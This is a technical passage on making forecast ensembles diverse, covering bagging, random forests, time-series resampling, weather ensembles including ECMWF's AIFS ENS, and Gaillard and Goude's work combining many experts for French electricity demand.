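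Herzog and Hertwig found a quicker way, which they call dialectical bootstrapping. The person assumes that the first estimate was wrong, thinks of reasons why, considers whether those reasons suggest it was too high or too low, and makes a new estimate. Among their students in Basel, averaging the two estimates reduced the error by about 4%, which was far more than the gain from just answering again and a little over half the gain from averaging with another student. In a later review, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) call the evidence for averaging one person's estimates somewhat mixed for questions where the range of reasonable answers has no clear limits.

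One person's repeated estimates draw on the same knowledge and biases, so their errors are usually more correlated than those of different people. Suppose each estimate has an expected squared error of 100, the errors of two people have a correlation of 0.5, and the errors of one person's repeated estimates have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging one estimate from each of two people lowers the expected squared error to 75. Averaging four estimates from one person lowers it only to 85, and adding more of that person's estimates could never bring it below 80.

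Graefe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Winkler and Clemen had each participant estimate the same quantities using six different strategies. This should have made each person's estimates as varied as possible. Even so, combining one estimate from each of two people was more accurate on average than combining four from the same person.

### Putting a panel together

An organiser can consider what each candidate knows and how they forecast before considering their accuracy. Armstrong recommends using at least five forecasts, and data from separate sources where possible. To forecast American imports of Japanese cars, for example, one person could use American import figures and another could use Japanese export figures, which often differ. If there are dozens of candidates with long records, the organiser can then keep the more accurate ones within each approach, so that the panel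 doesn't end up with only one approach.

Each member should write down a forecast, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's. The organiser should not reveal their own view either. Duke Fuqua suggests that people seeking advice can mention that they have an answer in mind without saying what it is. It also helps to ask what members consulted, because forecasts made separately can still share an error if everyone asked the same language model. If discussion seems useful, several small groups are safer than one large meeting, and the organiser should keep the original forecasts to check later whether discussion helped.

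People should agree on the rule for combining the forecasts before anyone sees them, so that they can't choose the rule that gives the answer they want. Equal weights are a sensible default, but they give the most weight to whichever approach produced the most forecasts. To avoid this, Graefe and colleagues averaged the forecasts for six American presidential elections within each of four methods (polls, expert judgment, statistical models and a betting market) and then averaged the four results. This gave the betting market a quarter of the weight, even though there was only one suitable market and there were several models.

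## Varying the data, the models and the starting conditions

Statistical models don't exchange information, but models of the same kind fitted to the same data will still make many of the same errors. An organiser can make them differ by varying the data used to fit each model, the kind of model, or a simulation's starting conditions. These methods don't reward differences between the models' forecasts, unlike some of the training penalties covered later.

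### Bagging

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", fits the same kind of model to many altered copies of one dataset. Breiman (1996) described the procedure in *Bagging Predictors*. To make each copy, called a "bootstrap sample", the forecaster draws N cases at random from a dataset of N cases, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases will appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster makes a few dozen of these samples, fits a model to each, and averages the models' forecasts.

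A single draw misses a given case with probability 1 − 1/N, so a sample of N draws misses it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. This is 0.349 for ten cases and approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows. Each model's training sample therefore omits about 37% of the cases. Forecasting each case with only the models that were not trained on it gives the out-of-bag error, a measure of accuracy that needs no separate test data.

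Breiman bagged 25 regression trees on each of five datasets. The squared error on new cases was 21% to 46% lower than that of a single tree fitted to all the training data. For Boston house prices, the error fell from 20.0 to 11.6. This is a harder test than comparing the ensemble with its average member, because a tree fitted to all the data should be more accurate than one fitted without 37% of it.

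Bagging suits trees because they are unstable. Replacing a few cases can change an early split, which changes every split below it. Bagging does little for stable methods and can make them slightly worse. In one of Breiman's simulations, a linear regression had 30 possible inputs and 60 cases to learn from. Bagging often helped when a search selected a few inputs for the regression, because small changes in the data changed the selection. When the regression used nearly all the inputs, bagging increased the error.

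The simplest stable forecast is the mean of past values. A textbook chapter, *Random Forests*, shows that the means of two bootstrap samples have a correlation of about 0.5. If the original mean has variance v, each bootstrap mean has a variance of about 2v. The formula for correlated errors then gives the average of ten bootstrap means a variance of 2v(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.1v. As more are averaged, the variance falls towards v, so averaging only removes the variance that resampling added.

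### Random forests

Bagged trees can still be quite similar, because an input that predicts well tends to determine the first split in most of them. A random forest makes the trees less similar by limiting each split to a few randomly chosen inputs.

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) proves that a very large forest's expected squared error is at most the average tree's squared error multiplied by the correlation between the trees' errors, provided that the trees have no overall bias. The table shows three of the paper's eight datasets. Breiman estimated the values in the middle two columns from omitted cases and the others from separate test cases.

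| Dataset | Bagging, squared error | Average tree in the forest | Error correlation | Forest, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 11.4 | 26.3 | 0.45 | 10.2 |
| Ozone levels | 17.8 | 32.5 | 0.55 | 16.3 |
| Age of abalone | 4.9 | 8.3 | 0.56 | 4.6 |

For the house prices, the limit is 26.3 × 0.45, or about 11.8. The forest beat bagging on seven of the eight datasets and was almost level on the other. Breiman also trained every tree on all the cases but added random noise to the outcomes, which did better than resampling on most of the datasets, so bootstrap samples are only one of the effective ways to make trees differ.

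The textbook chapter gives a much lower typical correlation between trees, 0.05 or less, because its figure covers only how the trees' forecasts would vary together if the training data changed. Breiman's figure also includes the noise in the outcomes and any bias at particular inputs, which all the trees share. Averaging can therefore remove almost all of the trees' variance and still leave about half of their squared error.

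Allowing fewer inputs at each split lowers the correlation between trees but raises their bias, because trees often have to split on an unhelpful input. The usual default for regression is a third of the inputs. When predicting Californian house prices from eight inputs, allowing six at each split worked much better than the default of two. The restriction does the most harm when few inputs are useful. If only two of 102 inputs are useful and each split chooses among ten, a useful one is available at only 19% of splits.

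Breiman thought the accuracy of forests showed that they also reduced bias, although he said the mechanism was not obvious. The *Random Forests* chapter argues convincingly that averaging the trees can reduce variance but not bias, because they all follow the same random procedure. Their bias is typically larger than that of an ordinary full-depth tree, because each tree is restricted in the cases and inputs it can use.

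### Resampling a time series

Ordinary bagging fails on time series because it destroys the order of the observations. If we draw months at random from ten years of sales, a December may follow a May and the growth over the decade disappears. A forecasting model fitted to the resampled series would learn nothing about trends, seasons or how one month affects the next.

In *Bagging exponential smoothing methods using STL decomposition and Box–Cox transformation*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2016) avoid this by resampling only the part of a series that its trend and seasonal pattern don't explain. The procedure has six steps.

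1. Transform the series so that its fluctuations are about the same size throughout. The Box–Cox transformation replaces each value y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, or with log y if λ is 0.
2. Split the result into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder.
3. Draw blocks of consecutive values from the remainder at random and join them into a new remainder. A series of 126 months has 103 possible blocks of 24 months.
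4. Add the trend and seasonal pattern back, and reverse the transformation.
5. Fit an exponential smoothing model to the original series and to each new one.
6. Average the forecasts.

Drawing whole blocks keeps most of the correlation between neighbouring months. But every new series has the same trend and seasonal pattern, so if step 2 counts a temporary boom as part of the trend, all the models will be fitted to data with the same error.

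In 2014, Bergmeir and colleagues reported results for bagging on 2,829 series from the M3 competition, a successor to the M-competition, using 30 versions of each series to make an ensemble. They measured error with the symmetric MAPE, which divides the size of each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. On monthly data, bagging lowered the error from 14.38% to 13.74%, better than any of the original competitors. They concluded that this lead was statistically significant, but in their own test the difference from two competitors was not significant (p = 0.087). On yearly data, a slightly different version of the method lowered the error from 18.66% to 17.49%. On quarterly data, bagging raised the error slightly, but not significantly.

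### Why bagging helps exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing models have little variance compared with trees, so it is surprising that bagging helps them. Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018) investigated why in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*. Exponential smoothing has up to 30 forms, some with a trend and some without, and software usually selects one by balancing fit against complexity. For one monthly series, the software selected a form with no trend for the original data. It selected the same form for only 27 of the 99 resampled versions, and a form with a trend for about a third.

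Bagging therefore varies the data, the form of the model and its parameters (such as how quickly it forgets old observations) at once. Petropoulos and his co-authors varied them one at a time on 4,004 series from the M and M3 competitions. To vary only the form, they counted how often the software selected each form across the resampled series, then fitted those forms to the original data and weighted the forecasts by the counts. They repeated the tests with ARIMA models. The table shows the average symmetric MAPE.

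| What varies | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one selected model) | 13.90% | 14.71% |
| Data, form and parameters (bagging) | 13.70% | 14.04% |
| Form only | 13.65% | 13.99% |
| Parameters only | 13.76% | 14.45% |
| Data only | 13.95% | 14.48% |

Varying the model form alone did slightly better than full bagging in both families. The separate gains don't add up to the gain from bagging, so we can't assign each source a fixed share of it. But the result suggests that resampling a time series helps mainly by reducing reliance on an arbitrary choice of a single model.

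If so, resampling may be unnecessary. Petropoulos and colleagues fitted every form of exponential smoothing to the original data and weighted the forms by the criterion normally used to select one. The error was 13.60%, lower than with any resampling method. ARIMA has no finite list of forms, so resampling is useful for choosing which forms to include. The differences for exponential smoothing are small, and bagging was again worse than a single model on the quarterly data.

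### Combining different kinds of model

All forms of exponential smoothing extrapolate a series in a similar way, so adding other families of models can make the forecasts differ more. R-bloggers' *A forecast ensemble benchmark* combined exponential smoothing, ARIMA and the Theta method, which averages a straight-line trend with a smoothed forecast. It used the M3 data, so its results are roughly comparable with those for bagging. For ordinary exponential smoothing, the two sets of results differ by at most 0.11 percentage points. The first two columns of the table come from the 2018 study of bagging.

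| M3 series | Exponential smoothing | Bagged exponential smoothing | Theta | Three families combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 17.11% | 17.03% | 16.76% | 16.04% |
| Quarterly | 9.60% | 9.75% | 9.20% | 9.01% |
| Monthly | 14.14% | 13.63% | 13.86% | 13.54% |

A combination of three models from different families was more accurate than 100 fits of exponential smoothing, clearly on yearly and quarterly data but only slightly on monthly data. Part of the advantage comes from including Theta, the most accurate of the three. But the combination also beat Theta by 2% to 4% on all three types of data, even though it included ARIMA, the least accurate. The comparison slightly favors the combination, because it was the best of the ensembles that R-bloggers tried on these data.

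Models of the same family can also differ in their training window, the amount of past data they use. A model with a short window adapts quickly when conditions change, while one with a long window is less sensitive to noise. Wang and colleagues describe sudden changes in conditions, called structural breaks, as a common reason for combining models.

Suppose monthly sales fluctuate independently around a level with a standard deviation of 12. One model forecasts the mean of the last 12 months, and the other forecasts the mean of the last 48. The table shows their expected squared errors in estimating the current level.

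| What happened | 12 months | 48 months | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level stayed the same | 12 | 3 | 5.25 |
| The level rose by 4 a year ago | 12 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Average if both are equally likely | 12 | 7.5 | 6.4 |

The combined forecast is the best of the three on average, although the long window is better when nothing has changed. In the second row, the 12-month mean has no bias and the 48-month mean is too low by 3. If the level had risen only last month, both means would be too low, and averaging them could not correct the error. If the rise had been 20, the short window alone would be much better than the combination. Combining different windows therefore protects against moderate changes whose timing is unknown.

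Changing the time scale works in a similar way. We can forecast monthly sales directly, or add them up into yearly totals, forecast the next total and divide it among the months. Yearly totals smooth out seasonal swings and much of the noise, so a trend is easier to see, but ten years of data provide only ten totals. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers use the term "wisdom of the data" for such methods of forecasting several versions of one series.

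Giving models different inputs diversifies them further, because one model may then have information that the others lack. A demand model that uses temperature can predict the effect of a cold spell, which a model based only on past demand will miss. As with Broomell and Budescu's human experts, the benefit is small if the inputs are strongly correlated. Withholding a vital input just to make a model different usually reduces accuracy more than the added diversity improves it.

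### Weather ensembles

A weather model simulates the atmosphere from an estimate of its state at the start of the forecast. The estimate contains errors because observations are incomplete. The atmosphere amplifies small differences, so two runs that start almost identically can give different weather a week later. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times, changing the starting state slightly each time. The changes are about as large as the likely errors in the estimate, and some centres favour the changes that will grow fastest.

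Averaging the runs removes details that differ between them, such as the exact position of a storm, but it can't correct the starting estimate. The runs all begin near that estimate, so if it is too warm, most of them will be too. While the differences between runs are still small, the average is nearly the same as a single run from the starting estimate. The runs are mainly useful for showing how uncertain the forecast is.

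Changing the starting state does not account for errors in the model itself. Yan and Tang (2012) list three ways to represent these errors: changing uncertain parameters between runs, adding random variations to processes too small for the model to simulate (such as individual clouds), and using several different models. They cite earlier work in which using several models was the best of the three for climate forecasts less than five months ahead.

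Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, tested a combined forecast from seven European models of the ocean and atmosphere. For every year from 1980 to 2001, each model produced nine six-month runs from each of four starting dates. The combined forecast pooled all the runs with equal weights.

They compared forecasts of sea temperature in the Niño-3.4 region of the tropical Pacific, which is used to track El Niño. They scored the forecasts by the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal. On average, a single model's correlation was about 10% lower than the combined forecast's, and the worst was more than 40% lower. Across eight combinations of season and forecast horizon, the best single model for each was never more than 8% lower, and it sometimes matched or beat the combined forecast.

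However, the best model varied from case to case. Six of the seven came first, alone or tied, in at least one of the eight cases. At the longer horizon, one was the best for forecasts starting in November and the worst for those starting in February. Another came first most often, yet in one case its correlation was 30% below the combined forecast's. A forecaster who had to choose one model in advance could easily have lost more than the 8%. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that the combined forecast did better partly because errors offset one another, but especially because it was more consistently accurate and better calibrated.

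The combined forecast had 63 runs and each model only nine, but the formula for correlated errors suggests that the larger number of runs explains little of the result if models have substantial errors of their own. Suppose each run has an error variance of 100, half of it shared by every run of the same model. Averaging nine runs of one model reduces the variance to 55.6, and averaging 63 reduces it only to 50.8. Averaging nine runs from each of seven models reduces it to 29.4 if the shared parts have a correlation of 0.5 between models.

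Hagedorn and colleagues measured each model's forecasts relative to that model's own average, which removes any constant bias before the forecasts are combined. Combining the seven models could still offset errors that varied from year to year, but not mistakes in the estimated state of the atmosphere, because all seven took that estimate from the same historical archive.

### Machine-learned weather ensembles

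The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one in July 2025. A single neural network produces all the members. According to ECMWF, the network receives different random noise for each member, both in training and when forecasting. It learns how the noise should affect the forecast, so nobody has to specify which physical processes to vary.

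According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, training compares two members at a time with the actual weather. The loss is a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of error for whole distributions. With two members it is close to

average distance of the members from the outcome − half the distance between the members

If tomorrow's temperature will be either 10 or 20 degrees with equal probability, a network that always forecasts 15 has a loss of 5. Suppose instead that each of its two members is 10 or 20 at random. Half the time the members differ, and the loss is 5 − 5 = 0. The other half they agree, and are either exactly right or wrong by 10, so the loss averages 5. The network therefore lowers its average loss to 2.5 by producing members that differ. It can't gain by exaggerating the spread, though. If the temperature were always 15, the random members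 would still have an average loss of 2.5, while a constant forecast of 15 would have a loss of 0.

ECMWF reported at the launch that AIFS ENS was up to 20% better than leading physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature, and produced forecasts over ten times faster. The physics-based ensemble had a finer grid, with points about 9 km apart, compared with 31 km for AIFS ENS. ECMWF introduced the second version of AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026.

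The ensemble's members all start from states that a physics-based system has estimated. They also share one set of learned weights, so adding more noise will not offset an error that the network makes in all of them. Adding machine-learned models from other organisations would help with such errors, but perhaps less than expected, because several of the best known were trained on the same ECMWF archive of past weather. A physics-based model is more likely to make different errors, and ECMWF is exploring hybrid systems that use both kinds of model.

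### Choosing what to vary

Each method can offset only errors that differ between the members it creates.

| What varies | Errors that can offset one another | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases, or the inputs available at each split | Those due to the particular sample or to chance in fitting | Bias of the method, and faults in the data |
| Model family, training window, inputs or time scale | Those due to one model's assumptions or missing information | Assumptions and gaps that all the models share |
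| Starting state | Details that depend on small unknown differences at the start | Errors in the model and in the starting estimate |

A quick way to choose what to vary is to refit the current model to a few resampled datasets. Bagging is likely to help if the forecasts change a lot, as they do with deep trees. If they hardly change, bagging has little variance to remove, and adding another model family or source of information is more promising. For a simulation, the equivalent test is to make small changes to the starting state and check whether they produce a wide enough range of forecasts. If outcomes fall outside that range far too often, adding another model will probably help more than running the same one more times.

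## Building new experts for French electricity demand

Most research on combining forecasts takes the experts as given and looks for better weights. Gaillard and Goude (2015), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating experts*, used existing weighting rules and looked for better experts. They worked at EDF, France's historical electricity supplier, which plans its production from daily demand forecasts. Overestimates lead to wasteful overproduction, and underestimates can cause blackouts. Starting from three good models, they built 130 more in four ways. The combined forecast of all 133 had an RMSE 25% below that of the best single model.

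### The best mixture and the cost of learning it

An aggregation rule recalculates the experts' weights as outcomes arrive, using only past results. Gaillard and Goude split its average squared error into two parts:

error of the rule = error of the best fixed mixture + average regret

The best fixed mixture is an oracle with the constant weights that would have given the lowest error over the whole test period. The rule has to learn its weights as it goes along, and its regret is its extra error compared with the oracle.

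Adding an expert can't make the oracle worse, because the oracle can give that expert a weight of zero. It improves if the new expert differs usefully from every mixture of the existing ones. But each new expert gives the rule another weight to learn, so regret can rise. A near-copy of an existing expert barely improves the oracle and may still increase regret.

Theory gives upper limits on this regret. For ML-Poly, one of the rules that Gaillard and Goude used, *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks to Forecast Electricity Consumption* (2024) describes the limit as roughly the square root of the number of experts divided by the number of days. Going from 3 experts to 133 would raise that limit by a factor of about 6.7. For exponential weighting, the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of experts, so it would only about double. Actual regret can be much lower than these worst-case limits.

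The oracle also depends on which weights we allow. A convex mixture has weights of zero or more that add up to one, so its forecast lies between the lowest and highest expert forecasts. A linear mixture can have any weights, including negative ones. The best linear mixture is at least as accurate as the best convex one, but its weights are usually harder to learn.

### Four rules for learning the weights

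Exponential weighting gives expert k the weight

exp(−ηLₖ) / (sum of exp(−ηLⱼ) over all experts j)

where Lₖ is the expert's total squared error so far and η is the learning rate. Suppose two experts have totals of 10 and 12. If η is 0.5, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If η is 0, both get 0.5, and if it is very large, the leader gets nearly everything. Gaillard and Goude chose η as they went along, using whichever value would have worked best up to that point.

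Fixed share is a variant that also guarantees every expert a small minimum weight, so an expert that has forecast badly for months can regain influence quickly if conditions change.

For each expert, ML-Poly keeps a running total of how much better that expert has done than the combined forecast. It gives no weight to experts with negative totals. It weights the others in proportion to their total multiplied by a learning rate, which it sets automatically for each expert.

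Ridge regression finds the weights that minimize the combined forecast's past squared error plus a penalty for moving far from equal weights. It produces linear mixtures, so it can use negative weights to exploit correlations between experts.

In their basic form, all of these rules except ridge regression reward experts for being accurate individually. That would undervalue an inaccurate expert whose errors offset everyone else's. Gaillard and Goude therefore used a standard modification called the gradient trick, which replaces an expert's squared error with

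2 × (combined forecast − outcome) × expert's forecast

Suppose the outcome is 100 and the combined forecast is 104. An expert that forecast 101 has a loss of 808, and one that forecast 85 has a loss of 680. The second expert has the lower loss despite its much larger error, because giving more weight to a low forecast would have brought the combined forecast down. When the combined forecast is too low, high forecasts have the lower loss. An expert that is always low by the same amount therefore gains nothing in the long run if the combined forecast is right on average.

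### Three models and 244 test days

The data cover half-hourly demand on EDF's French market from January 2008 to June 2012, along with weather variables such as temperature and cloud cover. Every day at noon, the rules forecast the next 48 half-hours. Gaillard and Goude left out public holidays and the days next to them. They fitted the models to data through August 2011 and tested them on 244 days from September 2011 to mid-June 2012. They report 1,452 training days, but the dates they give span only 1,339, so either the count or the dates must be wrong.

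The three chosen models work in very different ways. The generalized additive model adds up smooth curves, each showing how demand responds to one influence, such as temperature. Curve linear regression treats a whole day's demand as a single curve, reduces it to a few numbers and predicts those with a linear regression. The kernel wavelet model looks for past days with similar patterns and uses only past demand data, so errors in weather forecasts don't affect it.

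The best of the three had an RMSE of 744 MW and a MAPE of 1.29%. Combining them lowered the RMSE to between 624 and 638 MW, depending on the rule, and the MAPE to about 1.06%. Three of the four rules did slightly better than the best fixed mixture, which had an RMSE of 629 MW. This is possible because the rules could change their weights during the year.

The table shows the RMSE in megawatts for each set of experts, and every set includes the original three. The table omits fixed share because its RMSE was always within 5 MW of that of exponential weighting.

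| Experts | Number | Best convex mixture | Best linear mixture | Exponential weighting | ML-Poly | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 3 | 629 | 629 | 624 | 626 | 638 |
| Plus bootstrapped | 63 | 601 | 571 | 614 | 612 | 629 |
| Plus specialised | 27 | 604 | 582 | 609 | 602 | 613 |
| Plus two-scale | 4 | 596 | 595 | 601 | 605 | 605 |
| Plus offsetting | 48 | 543 | 528 | 609 | 588 | 578 |
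| All | 133 | 521 | 479 | 578 | 565 | 557 |

The new experts improved the combined forecast because their errors differed from those of the experts already in it, although none of the new experts was clearly more accurate than the best original model.

Gaillard and Goude treat differences of more than 10 MW as significant. That margin is about what we would get by treating all 11,712 test half-hours as independent. Errors in neighbouring half-hours are usually correlated, so the uncertainty in each RMSE is probably greater. But all the methods were tested on the same days, which makes the differences between them more reliable than the individual RMSEs.

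### Bootstrapped and specialised experts

The simplest method was to fit each of the three models to 20 bootstrap samples of the training days, which produced 60 new experts. This lowered the RMSE by only 6 to 14 MW. The RMSE of the best linear mixture fell by 58 MW, so the bootstrapped experts differed enough that ideal weights would have produced a larger gain. But many of the experts were versions of the same model with highly correlated errors, and ridge regression could not estimate those weights well enough.

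Specialised experts are versions of a model trained with more weight on some days than on others. Gaillard and Goude rescaled a temperature variable, z, to run from 0 to 1. They weighted each training day by z² in one version of the model and by (1 − z)² in another, so a warm day with a z of 0.9 counted 81 times as much in the first version as in the second. They did this with four variables, which were the day's average, highest and lowest temperatures and the change since the day before. Training two versions of three models for each variable produced 24 experts.

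The specialised experts often forecast poorly on their own, and they did not always beat the original models even in the conditions they specialised in. Yet adding these 24 improved every rule more than adding the 60 bootstrapped experts. Random resampling changes which days a model is trained on but leaves the mix of conditions roughly the same, whereas weighting by temperature makes the models differ more systematically.

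Gaillard and Goude first gave each day a weight of either 0 or 1, depending on whether the temperature variable was above a threshold, but the resulting experts were unstable and performed poorly. A model trained only on cold days has much less data, whereas the smooth weights let it learn something from nearly every day.

### The two-scale model

Adding a single two-scale model helped about as much as adding all 24 specialised experts. This model splits demand into a medium-term part, which depends on the weather and the calendar, and a short-term remainder. One generalized additive model estimates the medium-term part. A second is fitted to the first one's errors over the last 30 days and corrects its next forecast.

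The idea came from *GEFCom2012* by Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude (2014), who developed it for an international forecasting competition covering 20 zones. In their version, a smooth trend captured slow changes in how people use electricity, an additive model captured the effects of the weather and the calendar, and a random forest trained on the previous four weeks predicted the remaining errors. They wanted the random forest to pick up influences missing from the data, such as changes to the network or to tariffs.

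Nedellec and colleagues describe the short-term part as a local correction of bias. Liu and Vasnev applied the same principle to the 1953 airline forecasts when they subtracted half of the previous month's error. The short-term correction probably explains why one expert could add so much. The original three models were fitted once, on data ending in August 2011, while the two-scale model kept adjusting to recent demand. Gaillard and Goude applied the method only to the additive model, so they don't know how much two-scale versions of the other two would have added.

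### Training an expert to offset another

The most effective recipe trained new experts to make up for the errors of existing ones. Let y be the outcome, x an existing expert's forecast and g a number between 0 and 1. The new expert learns to predict

(y − gx) / (1 − g)

instead of y. Suppose demand is 100, the existing expert says 104 and g is 0.5. The target is (100 − 52)/0.5 = 96. If the new expert says 96, it misses the outcome by 4, just as the existing expert does, but the mean of their forecasts is exactly 100.

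The target is chosen to make the mixture accurate. If the new expert forecasts z, the mixture gx + (1 − g)z misses the outcome by (1 − g) times the distance between z and the target. Minimising the new expert's squared distance from the target therefore also minimises the mixture's squared error. The new expert's accuracy on its own is not part of the training objective.

The value of g determines how strongly the new expert must compensate. We can rewrite the target as

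y − (x − y) × g/(1 − g)

which is the outcome minus a multiple of the existing expert's error. If g is 0.5 the multiple is 1, but if g is 0.9 it is 9, and the target in the example becomes 64. Large values therefore risk producing unstable experts. With a g of 0.1 the target is 99.6, which is almost the outcome itself, so the new expert will be little different from one trained in the ordinary way.

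Gaillard and Goude used five values of g, from 0.5 to 0.9. For each value, they paired each of the three models as the existing expert with each of the three as the new one, which gave 45 combinations in total. They call the new experts "boosted", after boosting, a family of machine-learning methods in which each new model is trained to correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

The recipe works only if the existing expert's errors are partly predictable. The errors are known during training, but on a new day the new expert has to infer from the weather or recent demand whether the existing one is likely to forecast too high. For example, if the existing expert regularly overestimates demand on mild evenings, the new one can learn to forecast too low on those evenings. If the errors are random, a large g only adds noise to the new expert's training data.

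With the offsetting experts, the best convex mixture had an RMSE of 543 MW and the best linear mixture 528 MW. Gaillard and Goude's text swaps these figures, but their table must be right because every convex mixture is also a linear one. Ridge regression reached 578 MW and ML-Poly 588 MW. Exponential weighting stayed at 609 MW, no better than with the specialised experts. The choice of rule may have mattered more here because an offsetting expert is most useful alongside the expert it was trained to offset, and at about the right weight.

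### More experts, more regret

Squaring the RMSEs of ridge regression and the best linear mixture shows how the two parts of the error changed. The figures below are in thousands of square megawatts.

| Experts | Best linear mixture | Average regret | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 396 | 11 | 407 |
| Plus bootstrapped | 326 | 70 | 396 |
| Plus specialised | 339 | 37 | 376 |
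| Plus two-scale | 354 | 12 | 366 |
| Plus offsetting | 279 | 55 | 334 |
| All | 229 | 81 | 310 |

The 60 bootstrapped experts improved the oracle by 70, but regret rose by 58 and cancelled most of the benefit. The two-scale model improved the oracle by only 42 but left regret almost unchanged, so ridge regression gained far more from this one expert than from the 60 bootstrapped ones. With all 133 experts, the oracle improved by 166 and regret rose by 69.

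The oracle's improvement overstates how useful the new experts were, because its 133 weights are chosen in hindsight and some will fit chance patterns in the test period. Even experts with no useful information would lower the oracle's error a little.

Ridge regression was the least accurate rule with three experts but the most accurate with 133. Its RMSE with 133 experts was 557 MW, compared with 744 MW for the best single model. Roughly half of that improvement came from combining the original three experts, and the rest came from adding the new ones. With the full set, ML-Poly and ridge regression both beat the best single expert on average at every half-hour of the day and in every month of the test. They began learning only on 1 September, but had almost no regret even in September and October.

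The aggregation rules themselves differed enough to be worth combining. A simple average of the ML-Poly and ridge forecasts had an RMSE of 541 MW, compared with 565 MW for ML-Poly alone and 557 MW for ridge alone. By the ambiguity decomposition, the root-mean-square difference between the two forecasts must have been about 297 MW. Weighting them with another aggregation rule gave an RMSE of about 548 MW, slightly worse than equal weights.

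### How many experts to keep

To see whether 133 experts were too many, Gaillard and Goude started with the best one and added the rest one at a time, each time choosing the expert that most improved the combined forecast over the test period. The best subsets brought the error of ridge regression below 530 MW and that of ML-Poly to about 545 MW. Subsets of 15 to 90 experts worked well.

The procedure used the test outcomes to decide which experts to keep, so nobody could have picked these subsets in advance. With up to 132 candidates at each step, some will look helpful by luck. The gap of nearly 30 MW between the full set and the best subset is therefore an optimistic estimate of what removing experts could achieve. Gaillard and Goude suggest finding a way to remove the less useful experts as the forecasts proceed.

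The same experiment provides better evidence that adding too many experts does little harm. Even with all 133, both rules were far more accurate than with the original three. An organiser who can't tell which new experts will help may do better to include them all, provided the rule limits how quickly or how far the weights can move.

The ranking of the recipes is less certain. The test covered one country and a single winter, and it left out holidays, when demand is unusual. The recipes also produced different numbers of experts, from 1 to 60. Gaillard and Goude tried several numbers of bootstrap samples and more than one way of specialising, but they split their data only into training and test sets. If they compared these options on the test set, the reported errors are slightly too low. All three original models were already well refined, and a company with weaker models might gain more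 by improving them than by building new experts around them.

### Experts that forecast only in some conditions

Gaillard and Goude's specialised experts forecast every day. Another approach is to let experts abstain when their forecasts are likely to be poor. In *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012) adapted several aggregation rules to these experts, also called "sleeping" experts.

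In one of these rules, abstaining experts keep their weights, and the rule rescales the weights of the active experts to sum to 1. If three experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the third abstains, the other two get 0.625 and 0.375. Once the outcome is known, the rule updates the weights of the first two experts and leaves the third at 0.2. Regret with respect to an expert includes only the times when that expert made a forecast.

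Devaine and colleagues tested their rules on two sets of EDF data. The Slovakian data contained three years of forecasts from 35 experts. Devaine and colleagues analysed the hour from 11:00 to 12:00, without any information about how these experts worked. The French data covered 320 days in 2007 and 2008 and included 24 experts. Fifteen were variants of EDF's own regression model, eight were generalized additive models, and one based its forecasts on similar past days. Twelve of the EDF variants differed only in how they treated heating, so they abstained in summer. The additive models abstained around public holidays, when EDF's forecasters already knew these models would do badly.

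The table shows the RMSE in megawatts. The two aggregation rules chose their own learning rates during the test and used the gradient trick.

| Forecast | Slovakia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all active experts | 31.1 | 724 |
| Best single expert, when active | 30.4 | 782 |
| Best fixed convex mixture | 29.2 | 683 |
| Exponential weighting | 28.4 | 640 |
| Fixed share | 28.5 | 623 |

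In France, fixed share had an RMSE 14% below that of equal weights and 9% below that of the best fixed mixture. The relative value of the experts changed during the year, so a rule that let them regain weight quickly did better. In Slovakia the improvements were smaller, and fixed share did better without the gradient trick, with an RMSE of 27.8 MW. The gradient trick helped in every other comparison between a rule with it and the same rule without it, often by a lot. Without it, exponential weighting in France did no better than equal weights.

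The French figure for the best single expert is misleading as a measure of skill. Devaine and colleagues scored each expert only when it was active, and many French experts were active mainly when demand was hard to predict. In Slovakia, some good experts made no forecasts at difficult times, which made their records look better. When choosing between two such experts, it is better to compare them at times when both made a forecast.

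Fifteen of the 24 French experts were versions of one model, so equal starting weights gave that model nearly two thirds of the total weight. Devaine and colleagues also tried giving each of the three kinds of model a third. This lowered the RMSE of ordinary exponential weighting from 724 to 696 MW, but it made almost no difference with the gradient trick, which can correct for duplicates because it already rewards experts for improving the combination. Starting with equal weights for each kind of model is therefore most useful when the record is short or the weights will stay fixed.

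The learning rates with the best theoretical worst-case guarantee were so low that the weights on the French data hardly moved from their starting values. Rates thousands of times higher worked much better, and choosing the rate from past performance came close to the best rate picked in hindsight.

Always picking the active expert closest to the outcome would have given an RMSE of 223 MW in France. The experts therefore disagreed a great deal, and at least one of them was often nearly right. Most of that potential improvement was out of reach because past performance only partly predicted which expert would be closest next. But combining the experts reduced the risk of very large errors, which are especially costly for an electricity company.

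### Later tests

Later studies have tried parts of this approach on other data, but none compared the same four recipes. The closest, *Ensemble Forecasting of Monthly Electricity Demand using Pattern Similarity-based Methods* (2020), compared five ways of varying models of the same kind. Training the models on different subsets of the data or of the input variables worked best, but the ensembles were not dramatically better than their members, which were similar enough to share many errors. Gaillard and Goude also found only a small gain from bootstrapped copies.

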